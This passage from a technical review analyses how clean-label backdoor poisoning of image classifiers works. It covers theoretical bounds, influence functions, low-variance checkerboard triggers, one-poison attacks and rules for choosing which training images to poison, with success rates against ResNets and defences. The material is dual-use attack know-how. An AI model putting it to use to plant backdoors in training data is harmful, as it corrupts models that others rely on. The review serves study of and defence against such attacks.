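$$\varepsilon < \frac{k}{N} \cdot \frac{\eta R G}{\lambda_{\min}}.$$

For $k = 5$ and $N = 50{,}000$, the first factor is 0.0001. The second depends mainly on the curvature, which Feng and colleagues don't report. The code page for their attack, NESA-Lab's *Eminence*, gives example settings with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights, and it guarantees a curvature of at least 0.0005 if the rest of the loss is convex, as it is for a linear layer on fixed features. Taking $R = 3.2$ and $G = 4.5$ from the toy network's prototypes, five poisoned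 images could overcome at most these leads:

| Smallest curvature | With the factor $\eta = 0.1$ | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00014 | 0.0014 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| 0.0005 | 0.28 | 2.8 |

The average clean cat image has a margin of 2, so five images could be far too few or plenty, depending on how flat the loss is in the trigger's direction. The proposition doesn't determine which, because it represents all the curvature with one constant.

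The formula also depends on $k$ and $N$ only through their ratio. If a trigger leaves its images trailing by a fixed amount, doubling the training set doubles the number of poisoned images needed. The failure rate in Proposition 1 falls exponentially with $k$, but the proposition relies on a condition on the poison rate, so it is no reason to expect image classifiers to behave like the language models of Souly and colleagues, where about 250 documents were enough at every size.

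### The exponential guarantee is weak for small numbers

Even when the band is narrow enough, the guarantee is weak for five images. Since $\mu$ is at most $B$, the exponent is at most $k/8$. The failure rate in the proof is therefore at least $e^{-k/8}$, which falls much more slowly than the $e^{-k}$ in the proposition.

| Poisoned images | Guaranteed success if $\mu = B$ | If $\mu = B/2$ |
|---|---|---|
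| 5 | 46% | 14% |
| 10 | 71% | 27% |
| 24 | 95% | 53% |
| 96 | over 99.9% | 95% |

These are lower limits, and an attack can do better. If $\mu$ equals $B$, every poisoned image has the largest possible effect and success is certain, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound here. The bound is also too loose to explain the measured results. With five poisoned images, the default attack failed on 0.6% of triggered images. A failure rate of $e^{-ck}$ would match that only if $c$ were about 1, eight times the largest value the proof allows.

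Feng and colleagues also claim experimental support. Their introduction describes controlled experiments in which the probability of relabelling the whole margin has an almost log-linear relationship with the number of poisoned images and exceeds 95% with five to ten. Success above 95% with five or ten images is well documented, but no table or figure in the paper shows the log-linear relationship. The main experiments all use a poison rate of 0.01%, as does the example on NESA-Lab's code page, and neither ablation varies it.

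### The bound on clean accuracy

The last step of the proof bounds the fraction of clean images whose predicted class can change. A parameter change of length $\rho$ can change any class score by at most $R\rho$, and so any margin by at most $2R\rho$. Only clean images with a margin below $2R\rho$ can change class, and by the fourth assumption they make up at most a fraction $2\nu R\rho$ of the data.

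As written, this step bounds the poisoned network's total error, which can't be right because it leaves out the images the clean network already misclassifies. ShadowPrint's clean ResNet-18, for example, misclassified almost half of TinyImageNet. The step works as a bound on the errors that poisoning adds.

The possible damage to clean images also grows with the attack's reach. The proof lets the poison overcome a lead of at most $R\rho$, while a clean image's margin might fall by up to twice that. If $R\rho$ is 0.28, as in the table of leads, and 10% of clean images have margins spread evenly between 0 and 1, then up to 5.6% of clean images could lose their labels. A flatter loss helps the attacker in the first half of the proposition but weakens the guarantee in the second half that clean images are unharmed. The proposition can guarantee both a successful attack and little damage only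 if the triggered images are much closer to the boundary than nearly all the clean ones.

Both halves keep the features fixed while the final layer moves. The proposition, however, is about a network whose feature extractor has changed too.

### How well influence functions predict real networks

There is good evidence that a few training images can move a boundary when the features are fixed. Koh and Liang froze all but the last layer of an Inception network and trained that layer on 1,800 images to separate dogs from fish. They then used influence functions to alter training images so slightly that the pixel values stayed the same when rounded to 8 bits. They attacked 591 test images separately. Altering one training image changed the prediction for 57% of them, and altering ten changed it for all but one. In another test, a single altered image changed the predictions for 16 of 30 photographs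 of the same dog, which is closer to what a trigger has to do. Koh and Liang expected such attacks to get harder as the training set grows.

If anything, influence functions underestimate the effect of one mislabelled image in this setting. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, trained a linear classifier on fixed ResNet-50 features of CIFAR-10 trucks and automobiles, with one mislabelled image added to the training set. The standard formula underestimated how much removing that image would change the network's prediction for it. Their correction for linear classifiers divides the estimate by $1 - h$, where $h$ is the image's leverage, its own share of the curvature in the direction of its features. For an image that resembles many others, $h$ is close to 0 and the correction is small. At $h = 0.9$, the corrected estimate is ten times the standard one. Poisoned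 images with unusual features might well have high leverage, in which case Proposition 1 would underestimate their effect.

Influence functions are less accurate for deep networks that train all their layers. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual effects in a convolutional network, but it had only 2,616 parameters. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) repeated the comparison on larger networks. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.42 for the test image with the highest loss and 0.26 for one with a typical loss. For a ResNet-50, the figures were 0.36 and 0.09, and on ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15. These tests were fairly lenient, since each retraining started from the already trained network.

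*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* explains much of the mismatch. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split it into five parts and found that three dominated. The formula describes a network that continues from its trained parameters instead of starting afresh; the damping term that makes the Hessian invertible keeps the estimate close to those parameters; and real training stops before it reaches a minimum. They found that influence functions are good at approximating the effect of removing an image while keeping the network's other predictions nearly the same. A backdoor victim trains from scratch with the poison already in the data, which the formula handles badly. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, add that the predictive power fades as training goes on, even without any randomness.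 The fifth assumption of Proposition 1 can also fail, because adding up first-order effects can be inaccurate for a group of images, as Basu, You and Feizi (2019) show in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*.

More recent methods avoid the Hessian. Kreer, Wu, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace it with statistics from many parameter settings near the trained one. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, differentiate through every step of training, so the loss doesn't have to be convex and training doesn't have to reach a minimum. They removed random sets of 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and predicted the resulting losses of a ResNet-9. MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. MAGIC becomes less accurate as more of the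 data changes. It also works only when a small change in an image's weight affects the result smoothly, and some training procedures have to be modified to make this true.

A linear estimate can be very accurate in a deep network, but the usual Hessian formula isn't a reliable way to get one. Results are mixed even in the newest tests. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without the sentences that teach a particular fact or grammatical rule. Influence functions picked out examples that were relevant on average but didn't always contain the fact or rule.

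A researcher could use MAGIC to test the central assumption of Proposition 1 directly. With the target's average lead across many triggered images as the quantity to predict, a single run would estimate how much each poisoned image contributes to that lead. On CIFAR-10, such a run takes about three to five times as much compute as training the network once.

### Capturing a whole cluster

There is a simpler explanation that needs no influence functions, no convexity and no average over poisoned images. Suppose training has finished and the network assigns one poisoned image, with features $z_p$, to the target class with margin $m$. For any other image with features $z$, the target's lead over a rival class is at least

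$$m - \|w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{other}}\| \, \|z - z_p\|,$$

because moving a distance $d$ in feature space can change the difference between two scores by at most $d$ times the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The network therefore gives the same label to every image within

$$\|z - z_p\| < \frac{m}{\|w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{other}}\|}$$

of the poisoned one, as long as this holds for each rival class. If a trigger gathers all its images into a cluster smaller than this radius, fitting one of them captures them all.

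In the toy network, the trigger that gathers images between the classes puts one cat at $(2.1, 2)$ and the other three images within 0.2 of it. Suppose the attacker labels that cat "dog", and training fits it by adding 0.4 to the dog score. Its margin is then 0.3 and the radius is $0.3/1.41 \approx 0.21$, so the network classifies all four triggered images as dogs. The two clean cats keep their labels because their cat scores were 1 and 2 higher than their dog scores. One poisoned image is enough in this example, and the calculation doesn't involve the size of the training set.

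The training set affects only whether the network fits the poisoned image. In NESA-Lab's example settings, the network trains for 200 passes, so it trains on each poisoned image about 200 times, and the push from that image stays large until the network predicts its assigned label. In Proposition 1, by contrast, the poison makes one small contribution to an average. The process is the same whether the assigned label is true or false.

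The same inequality also limits the attacker. A clean cat within the radius would also be classified as a dog, so if the clean cats are still classified as cats, the margin can't be more than the length of the weight difference times the distance to the nearest clean cat. The attacker needs a cluster that is small compared with its distance from clean images of other classes, but the cluster doesn't have to lie exactly between the classes.

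All of this must be true in the victim's feature space at the end of training, and Feng and colleagues don't report how tight the cluster is in any victim. Transfer between architectures suggests that some of the clustering survives, but high success rates don't prove it, since the poison itself may train the victim's feature extractor to group triggered images. The argument also depends on the victim fitting the poisoned images well, which stronger regularisation or a shorter training schedule might prevent. It doesn't explain why the attack should need five images instead of one, and a theorem about linear classifiers in the next section also needs only one.

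The most direct check is to train a victim model, record the features of the poisoned images and of several thousand triggered test images, and count how many test images fall within the capture radius. If nearly all of them do, the cluster explains the attack. If most fall outside and still get the target label, the result is less clear, because the radius assumes the worst direction, while most differences in a 512-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to the weight difference. In that case, it is better to measure the spread of the triggered images along the weight difference alone.

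Varying the number of poisoned images would distinguish the two accounts without looking inside the network. A researcher could run the attack with one to ten poisoned images, repeat each run with different random choices, and then repeat the experiment with half the training set. If the reasoning behind Proposition 1 is right, the attack's success rate should rise gradually with each added image, and the attack should need about half as many images with half the training set. If a tight cluster is responsible, the success rate in most single runs should end near 0% or near 100%, jumping as soon as the network fits one poisoned image, and halving the training set should make little difference.

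## A second explanation: directions in which clean images hardly vary

In the explanations so far, triggered images lie near the boundaries between classes, where a small change to the network can relabel them. A rival explanation, which doesn't depend on the boundaries, is that a trigger works if it moves images to places where there are almost no clean ones, because the network can learn a new rule there without misclassifying clean images. The toy network's third feature, which is zero in every clean image, is an extreme case.

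Researchers have proved more about this explanation than about the first one, and it has led to an attack that needs no surrogate model. But the proofs mostly cover simple models or high poison rates. The trigger that follows most directly from the theory also does badly on a real network.

### A sideways trigger

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) simulated two classes of points in two dimensions, which we can call cats and dogs. The cats are centred on $(-3, 0)$ and the dogs on $(3, 0)$. Both classes are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1.73 horizontally and 0.71 vertically. The attacker wants the classifier to label triggered images as dogs.

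A trigger of length 3 that points right moves the average cat to $(0, 0)$. This point is on the boundary but only 1.7 standard deviations from where the cat started, so many clean cats are still nearby. If the trigger points up instead, the average cat moves to $(-3, 3)$. It is no closer to the boundary, but it is now 4.2 standard deviations from where it started and has hardly any clean neighbours.

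Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, worked out how an ideal classifier would treat such a point. Let $\rho$ be the poison rate, $p(x)$ the density of clean images at $x$ and $q(x)$ the density of triggered ones. Where all the clean images are cats, the share of training images labelled "dog" is

$$\frac{\rho\, q(x)}{(1-\rho)\, p(x) + \rho\, q(x)}.$$

The ideal classifier predicts "dog" when this exceeds one half, which happens when $q(x)/p(x) > (1-\rho)/\rho$. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the triggered distribution must be 9,999 times as dense as the clean one. That isn't hard to achieve, because the density of a normal distribution falls very quickly. With an upward trigger of length $s$, the ratio at the average triggered cat is $e^{s^2}$, which is 8,103 when $s = 3$.

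| Poison rate | Length that relabels the average triggered cat | Length that relabels 97.7% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 0.01% | 3.0 | 4.8 |

Cutting the poison rate by a factor of 2,000 makes the required trigger only about 50% longer. With the longest trigger in the table, only about one clean cat in a million would be classified as a dog. A trigger pointing to the right wouldn't need any poison, but it would need a length of 6.5 to push 97.7% of cats over the existing boundary.

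This calculation explains why empty regions are attractive, but not why five images are enough. It assumes an ideal classifier that knows both densities exactly, as it would with unlimited data, whereas a real classifier has to infer from five examples that a whole region belongs to the dog class.

### What the risk bounds cover

Wang and colleagues' theorems deal with classifiers trained on limited data. They measure a classifier by its risk, the average gap between the probabilities it predicts and the true ones. If the gap is a simple absolute difference and the trigger is at right angles to the line between the class means, their upper bound on the risk for triggered images is

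$$r_{\text{triggered}} \le \frac{1}{\rho}\left(r_{\text{poisoned}} + h\right).$$

$r_{\text{poisoned}}$ is the risk on the mixture of clean and triggered images that the classifier trains on, and $h$ is the probability that a clean image's distance from its class mean, measured in the trigger's direction, is at least a quarter of the trigger's length. The bound for clean images is the same, with $1 - \rho$ in place of $\rho$.

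$h$ is smaller when the trigger is longer or lies in a direction in which clean images vary less. For normally distributed classes with the same covariance, Wang and colleagues prove that the best direction for a trigger of a given length is the one with the smallest variance, and that the trigger's length has to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n}$, where $n$ is the size of the training set. The logarithm comes from their definition of success, which requires the risk on both clean and triggered images to stay within a constant multiple of a clean model's risk. The clean model improves as $n$ grows, so the overlap between triggered and clean images has to shrink. Going from 100 training images to 50,000 would require a trigger about 53% longer.

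If clean images don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length along that direction succeeds. Images of handwritten digits come close to this, because their corners are almost always black. This is probably why a single bright pixel was enough in the BadNets experiments.

All these results assume that the poison rate stays fixed as the training set grows. The factor $1/\rho$ also makes the bound useless for the attacks with the fewest poisoned images. This factor appears because the classifier's risk is averaged over all the training data, of which triggered images make up only a share $\rho$. If the risk on the mixture is 0.05, the bound is at least 0.25 at a poison rate of 20%, which is informative. At 0.01% it is at least 500, which is uninformative because an absolute difference between two probabilities can never exceed 1.

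Wang and colleagues leave open what happens when the poison rate shrinks towards zero, and conjecture that the answer depends on the learning algorithm. Their example is a classifier that labels a new image by a vote among the $k$ training images nearest to it. With $k = 1$, a single poisoned image decides the label of every new image that has it as its nearest neighbour. With $k = 11$, five poisoned images can't win the vote on their own, however few clean images are nearby.

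Their simulation used 100 training points, a poison rate of 20% and triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 in five directions. Longer triggers lowered the error on both clean and triggered points. The error on triggered points was lowest when the trigger was perpendicular to the line between the classes. On CIFAR-10, raising the pixel value of a BadNets patch from 15 to 30 increased its success rate from 87% to 99%.

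They also found that WaNet and two other attacks change low-variance dimensions of CIFAR-10 images more than BadNets does, and took this as support for the theory. The support is weak, because WaNet was less reliable than BadNets in Tajalli and colleagues' tests despite fitting the theory better. WaNet's success varied widely between runs, even with far more poison than BadNets needed.

### When a stronger trigger backfires

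*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the finding that longer triggers work better. It studies linear classifiers on two normally distributed classes, when the number of pixel values in each image is comparable to the number of training images. The attacker takes images from one class, adds a trigger of length $\alpha$ and gives them the other class's label. The trigger is nearly perpendicular to the line between the class means.

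With a squared loss, the weight that the trained classifier puts on the trigger direction is approximately

$$h(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2},$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ don't depend on $\alpha$. (This $h$ is unrelated to the one in the risk bound.) The weight rises at first, peaks at $\alpha = \sqrt{B/C}$ and then falls. If the training trigger is very weak, the classifier hardly learns it. If it is very strong, a small weight is enough to fit the poisoned images, so training has no reason to make the weight larger.

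Whether the fall in the weight harms the attack depends on the trigger at test time, because the trigger's effect on the score is the weight multiplied by the test trigger's length. Taking $A = 4$, $B = 1$ and $C = 4$ as an example:

| Training length | Weight learned | Effect if the test length stays at 0.5 | Effect if the test length matches training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
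| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.94 |

The two results are consistent because they assume different test triggers. Flynn and colleagues hold the test trigger fixed, reasoning that an attacker may only be able to use a sticker of a certain size. Wang and colleagues use the same trigger in training and at test time, which *Lilith* (2026) points out is the usual practice. In that case the effect is $A\alpha^2/(B + C\alpha^2)$, which keeps rising towards $A/C$ as $\alpha$ grows.

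Flynn and colleagues tested their prediction on a ResNet-18 that distinguishes aeroplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10. They poisoned 5% of about 9,600 training images with a two-by-two-pixel patch. At test time the patch always had a length of 0.5, which changes each of its pixel values by about 37 on the 0–255 scale. As they made the training patch stronger, the attack's success rate rose and then fell, while clean accuracy kept rising. In another test they used directions of different variance as triggers, and the low-variance ones worked best. Their theory also singles out the direction of smallest variance, in agreement with Wang and colleagues.

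The backfiring probably matters much less when there are only a few poisoned images. The constant $C$ is roughly proportional to the poison rate, so the best training length grows as the rate falls. Lowering the rate from 5% to 0.01% makes the best length about 22 times as long, and an attacker may well reach the limits of the pixel range first. The formula describes a linear classifier at a fixed poison rate, so this is an extrapolation.

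### One poisoned example in a linear model

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case that Wang and colleagues left open. It proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor, even if the attacker has never seen the training data.

For a linear classifier, the attacker needs to know the architecture and learning algorithm, the number of training images $n$, the length $R$ of the longest clean image, a limit $B$ on the classifier's clean scores, and the weight $c$ that training puts on errors. The attacker picks a random direction and submits one example $x_p$ of length $r$ in that direction, labeled $+1$. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to every training image. Let $\tau$ be a small upper bound on the cosines of those angles.

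The proof is short. Training minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}\|f\|^2$ plus $c$ times the sum of the hinge losses, which penalise every example whose score in favour of its label is below 1. At the minimum, the weight vector $f$ is a sum of the examples on which the loss still acts, each multiplied by its label and by at most $c$. Suppose the poisoned example scored less than 1. It would then contribute $cr^2$ to its own score, and each clean image could subtract at most $c\tau Rr$, so

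$$\langle f, x_p \rangle \ge cr^2 - cn\tau Rr.$$

If $r$ is large enough, the right-hand side exceeds 1, which contradicts the assumption, so the classifier must have fitted the poisoned example. At test time the attacker adds $B x_p$ to an image. The image's own score is at least $-B$ and the trigger adds at least $B$, so the total is never negative and the classifier returns the attacker's label.

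The theorem requires only one poisoned example, but that example must be very long. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images of 3,072 pixel values, $\tau$ has to be about 0.088 for the condition on the angles to hold with 95% probability. The example would then be about 4,400 times as long as the longest clean image, and no valid picture can have pixel values that large. The required length also grows in proportion to $n$.

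If the attacker knows a direction along which clean images have no component, the term with $n$ disappears and any trigger length above $1/\sqrt{c}$ is enough. The poisoned classifier then makes exactly the same predictions on clean data as one trained without the poison. Wang and colleagues' theorem allows a trigger of any length in such a direction, but it applies to large training sets with a fixed poison rate. With a single poisoned example, the penalty on large weights sets a minimum length.

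Peinemann and colleagues extend the result to fully connected networks whose units output $\max(0, u)$. These networks must be very wide and have no constant terms, and their weights must stay close to their random starting values. The attacker also needs to know how sharply the network's output can change near the poisoned example. The convolutional networks in most backdoor experiments don't meet these conditions.

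In practice the poison could be much shorter than the theorem requires. In experiments on seven datasets, one poisoned example made the models give the attacker's label to all triggered test data in the classification tasks, sometimes with a modest loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, reduced to vehicles against animals, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean image, but the test-time trigger was about four times that length, so it would swamp the picture. The theorem shows that an attacker doesn't, in principle, need to know the boundaries or poison many images, but it doesn't explain attacks whose triggers leave the picture recognisable.

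### A trigger from a formula

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, turned the low-variance idea into a practical clean-label attack. They look for the pattern $\delta$ that moves images furthest relative to their natural variation, by maximising

$$\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

with a limit on how much any pixel can change. Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of clean images, and dividing by it makes a step count for more if clean images vary little in that direction. In the cat and dog example, a step of length 3 scores $9/0.5 = 18$ if it points up and $9/3 = 3$ if it points sideways.

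An attacker without any data can't estimate $\Sigma$. Yang and colleagues replace its inverse with a simple assumption about photographs, that neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. They also make the pattern change red, green and blue equally. The quantity to maximise becomes

$$\lambda \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (g_i - g_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i g_i^2,$$

where $g_i$ is the change to pixel $i$, between $-1$ and $1$, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. No term in the first sum can exceed 4 and none in the second can exceed 1. A checkerboard of single pixels reaches both limits everywhere, because each pixel is at $+1$ or $-1$ and all its horizontal and vertical neighbours are at the opposite value. It is therefore the best pattern under this assumption, whatever the constants are. The attacker scales it down and adds it to a few images of the target class. On CIFAR-10,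 this raises half the pixels by 10 on the 0–255 scale and lowers the other half by 10.

A ResNet-18 trained with 20 poisoned images, or 0.04% of CIFAR-10, gave the target label to 95.7% of triggered images. Making the trigger 1.5 times as strong at test time raised this to 99.8%. Yang and colleagues also tested the trigger on a clean CIFAR-10 network, a control that most of the earlier attacks lack. It produced the target label only 5.2% of the time, so nearly all the success came from the poison.

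| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of the target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 96.4% |
| CelebA-8 (faces) | 20 | 0.04% | 100% |
| IN-100 (100 ImageNet classes) | 520 | 40% | 83.8% |

On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image gave the attack an average success rate of 74%, or 96% when the trigger was made 50% stronger at test time. Most of the attack's effect therefore came from the first image. This is more consistent with the idea that fitting one poisoned image also captures many others than with the steady accumulation in Proposition 1.

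Transformers learned the checkerboard less well. With 20 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 50% of the time on a CCT and 36% on a small ViT. With 100 images, it succeeded 76% and 54% of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers need more data than CIFAR-10 provides, since these networks were also less accurate on clean images.

In the same comparison, Narcissus succeeded less than 1% of the time on CIFAR-10, far below the rate reported by Zeng and colleagues, who used a few more images, a stronger training trigger and much more amplification at test time. This shows that Narcissus depends on a strong test trigger, but it doesn't cast doubt on the original result.

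These experiments also show no clear sign that stronger training triggers reduce success in the range tested, as one would expect if the peak in success moves to stronger triggers at low poison rates. With the CIFAR-10 test trigger fixed at a strength of 10, success was 95.9% with a training strength of 4 and 95.7% with a training strength of 10. On IN-100, with the test trigger fixed at 24, raising the training strength from 12 to 16 raised success from 89% to 98%.

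### Low variance alone is not enough

Yang and colleagues compared eight patterns on CIFAR-10, each with 20 poisoned images and the same limit on pixel changes:

| Pattern | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.6% |
| Random black and white pixels | 4.2% |
| Low-variance pattern from the data, colours free | 10.2% |
| Low-variance pattern from the data, colours changed equally | 93.5% |
| Horizontal stripes | 58.4% |
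| Vertical stripes | 84.0% |
| Checkerboard of two-by-two blocks | 33.9% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.7% |

The third row is the most direct test of the theory. Yang and colleagues estimated the covariance matrix from the training images and searched for the best pattern with no other restriction. By the theory's measure, this pattern should have been at least as good as the checkerboard, but it almost completely failed, with a success rate of 10%. Making it change all three colours equally raised the rate to 93%. Horizontal and vertical stripes score the same under the simplified assumption about photographs, but their success rates differ by 26 percentage points.

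This is probably because a network responds more strongly to some directions in pixel space than to others. If its early layers discard a faint difference between colours, an image with very unusual pixels can still have fairly ordinary features. The region has to be empty in a space that the network uses, and pixel statistics only roughly indicate whether it is. Estimating the covariance of thousands of pixel values is also error-prone, which may have made the unrestricted pattern worse than the ideal one.

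The DSA attack searches for empty regions more directly. Wang, Li and Wong train a generator that makes a different perturbation for each image, changing pixel values by at most 4. A second network estimates how dense the clean and triggered images are at each point, and the generator learns to move images into regions where clean images are rare. Wang, Li and Wong train the two networks alternately, because each change to the trigger also changes the densities.

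This attack is an imperfect test of the low-density explanation because its objective uses a surrogate classifier and includes a small term that favors perturbations that push images into the target class, as a positive trigger does. The lowest poison rate was 0.5%, or 250 images on CIFAR-10, so the results don't show how well the attack works with very few poisoned images. At that rate DSA succeeded 97.8% of the time, but the ordinary BadNets patch reached 100% in the same comparison. Wang, Li and Wong designed DSA mainly to survive attempts to remove the backdoor, and its triggers are much fainter than a patch.

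### Where the two explanations disagree

An attacker evidently doesn't need to know where the class boundaries are. Yang and colleagues used no surrogate, and with some amplification at test time, one checkerboard image worked nearly as well on a ResNet-18 as five images do in the gathering attacks. The checkerboard was much fainter, changing pixels by at most 15 at test time, compared with up to 51 for Eminence. Knowing the boundaries may still help, particularly against transformers, where Eminence's reported success rates are far higher.

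The two explanations can both be partly right. In the toy network with a third feature, the poison has to change the weights less if the trigger reduces the cat's lead, as in the boundary explanation, or moves the image further along the unused feature, as in the low-variance explanation. A gathering trigger might do either or both. Its images could be in the ambiguous band and still be far from all clean images, because the band extends without limit in most directions.

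The two explanations make different predictions about a trigger that leaves images deep inside their original class but moves them far from clean images in a direction where clean images hardly vary. If closeness to the boundary matters most, this trigger should need many more poisoned images than one that leaves a small margin, but if distance from clean images matters most, it should work just as well. A researcher could test this by making many triggers, measuring the margins and the distance to clean images on a clean network, and checking which measure better predicts success with five poisoned images. The checkerboard's low success on clean networks weakly supports the second explanation, but images with the checkerboard could still have had small margins.

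If the low-variance explanation is right, the choice of target class should matter much less than it does for attacks that push images towards one class, because a trigger in an unused direction doesn't favour any class. Universal perturbations, which do push images towards one class, moved CIFAR-100 images into "bicycle" far more often than into "road". Yang and colleagues tried ten CIFAR-100 targets and got an average success rate of 97.6%, so none of the ten can have been below 76%. Gathering triggers should also work for any target, so this result doesn't count against them.

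Changing the clean data would be a more decisive test. Suppose the victim adds faint checkerboards of varying strength to clean images from every class and keeps their true labels. Clean images would then vary in the checkerboard direction, so if the low-variance explanation is right, the attack would need far more poisoned images. A trigger that works by leaving small margins should be largely unaffected, unless the checkerboard images also move the boundaries it relies on.

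## Whether the poisoned images themselves should lie near the boundary

An attacker has to choose a trigger and the images that will carry it. Most attacks so far focus on designing the trigger and pick the images at random. Feng and colleagues don't clearly separate the two choices. Their algorithm uses a trigger that is supposed to move any image near a boundary, so it never searches the training set for images that are already there. But their problem definition refers to "boundary samples chosen for poisoning", which suggests such a search.

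The choice of images can greatly affect the attack's success rate. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Matters*, put a BadNets patch on 23 randomly chosen images from Imagenette and repeated the experiment five times. The success rate averaged 68%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. When they chose the images by a rule instead, the standard deviation fell below 2 points, so most of the variation probably came from which images carried the patch.

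Several groups have proposed rules for choosing which images to poison, and two of these rules seem to contradict each other. One favours images near the boundary with the target class, while the other favours images far from the target class.

### Images that resist the target label

The oldest of these rules counts forgetting events. The attacker poisons a random set of images, trains a network on the result, and counts how often the network's classification of each poisoned image changes from the target class to another class between consecutive passes through the data. The attacker then replaces images that have few such events with new random ones and repeats the procedure. A forgotten image has crossed the boundary in the wrong direction, so the rule favours images whose triggered versions stay close to the boundary while training is still moving it. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection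 on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports that an extended version raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 87.1% with random images to 92.3%, at a poison rate of about 1%.

Counting forgetting events takes about ten full training runs. Wu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the count with a score that they can compute after six passes:

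$$\text{RD}(x') = \| p(x') - e_t \|_2.$$

Here $p(x')$ is the list of class probabilities that a partly trained, backdoored network assigns to the triggered image, and $e_t$ has a 1 for the target class and 0 for the others. With two classes, the score is $\sqrt{2}$ times the push from earlier, so it is 0.71 on the boundary and approaches 1.41 deep inside the wrong class. The attacker keeps the images with high scores, replaces the rest and repeats this ten times.

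Wu, Han and colleagues argue that an image far from the target class forces the network to reshape its boundary more than a closer one does. They support this with a drawing and a derivation. An image's gradient is the difference $p(x') - e_t$ multiplied by the sensitivity of the network's output scores to its parameters. The RD score keeps only the first factor, which amounts to assuming that the second is about the same for every image.

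On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, 35 images chosen this way gave success rates of 91% to 95%, depending on how the scoring network was trained, compared with 86% for random images. With 55 images, the rates were 96% to 99%, compared with 93%. But when the scoring network trained for more than 15 passes, the chosen images did worse than random ones. The paper's explanation is that the network has by then fitted the most influential images, so they get low scores. The score evidently measures how an image behaves early in training rather than a fixed distance to a boundary.

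### Images near the boundary

He, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, train a surrogate on clean data and look at each image before adding the trigger. They poison an image of class $y$ if

$$|p_y(x) - p_t(x)| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $t$ is the target class. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and "dog" as the target, a cat with probabilities of 48% for "cat" and 40% for "dog" qualifies, and one with 95% and 2% doesn't. Only 0.2% of CIFAR-10's training images qualify, or about 100, because the surrogate is confident about nearly everything it trained on.

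The rule treats similar probabilities for the two classes as a sign that the image is near the boundary between them, which can be wrong. If the surrogate classifies a cat as a truck with 97% probability, leaving 2% for "cat" and 1% for "dog", the image qualifies even though it is deep inside the truck region.

He et al. wanted poisoned images that are hard to detect. In their backdoored networks, randomly chosen poisoned images formed a separate cluster beside the clean images of the target class. The poisoned images that started closest to the centre of their true class tended to end up furthest from the target class.

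One analysis uses a support vector machine, a linear classifier that places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points on either side, called the support vectors. Each class fills a disc, and the attacker poisons a single image. Suppose the discs have radius 1 and are centred on a horizontal line, cats at 0 and dogs at 6, and the trigger moves an image 2 units towards the dogs. The clean boundary is at 3, so the trigger alone changes no labels. If the attacker adds one triggered cat labelled "dog", that cat becomes a support vector, and the new boundary lies halfway between it and the edge of the cats' disc at 1.

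| Poisoned cat before the trigger | After the trigger | New boundary | Triggered cats classified as dogs | Standard deviations from the average dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 93% | 9 |
| 0 (centre of the disc) | 2 | 1.5 | 80% | 8 |
| 1 (edge nearest the dogs) | 3 | 2 | 50% | 6 |

A cat that starts near the boundary looks less out of place among the dogs, but it captures fewer triggered images. He et al. note this trade-off but add an exception for weak triggers. If the trigger leaves the poisoned cat among the clean cats, no line can separate it from them, and with enough clean data the poison has no effect on the classifier. Poisoning an image near the edge of its class avoids this problem. In the example, however, a trigger of length 0.5 on the cat nearest the dogs would capture only 7% of triggered cats.

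Their experiments on CIFAR-10 used 100 poisoned images and a ResNet-18. Spectral Signature is a defence that looks for outliers in feature space.

| Trigger | Defence | Random | Forgetting events | Near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 93.6% |
| Blended | None | 89.7% | 93.1% | 86.5% |
| BadNets | Spectral Signature | 0.5% | 4.7% | 20.2% |
| Blended | Spectral Signature | 43.7% | 42.6% | 55.7% |

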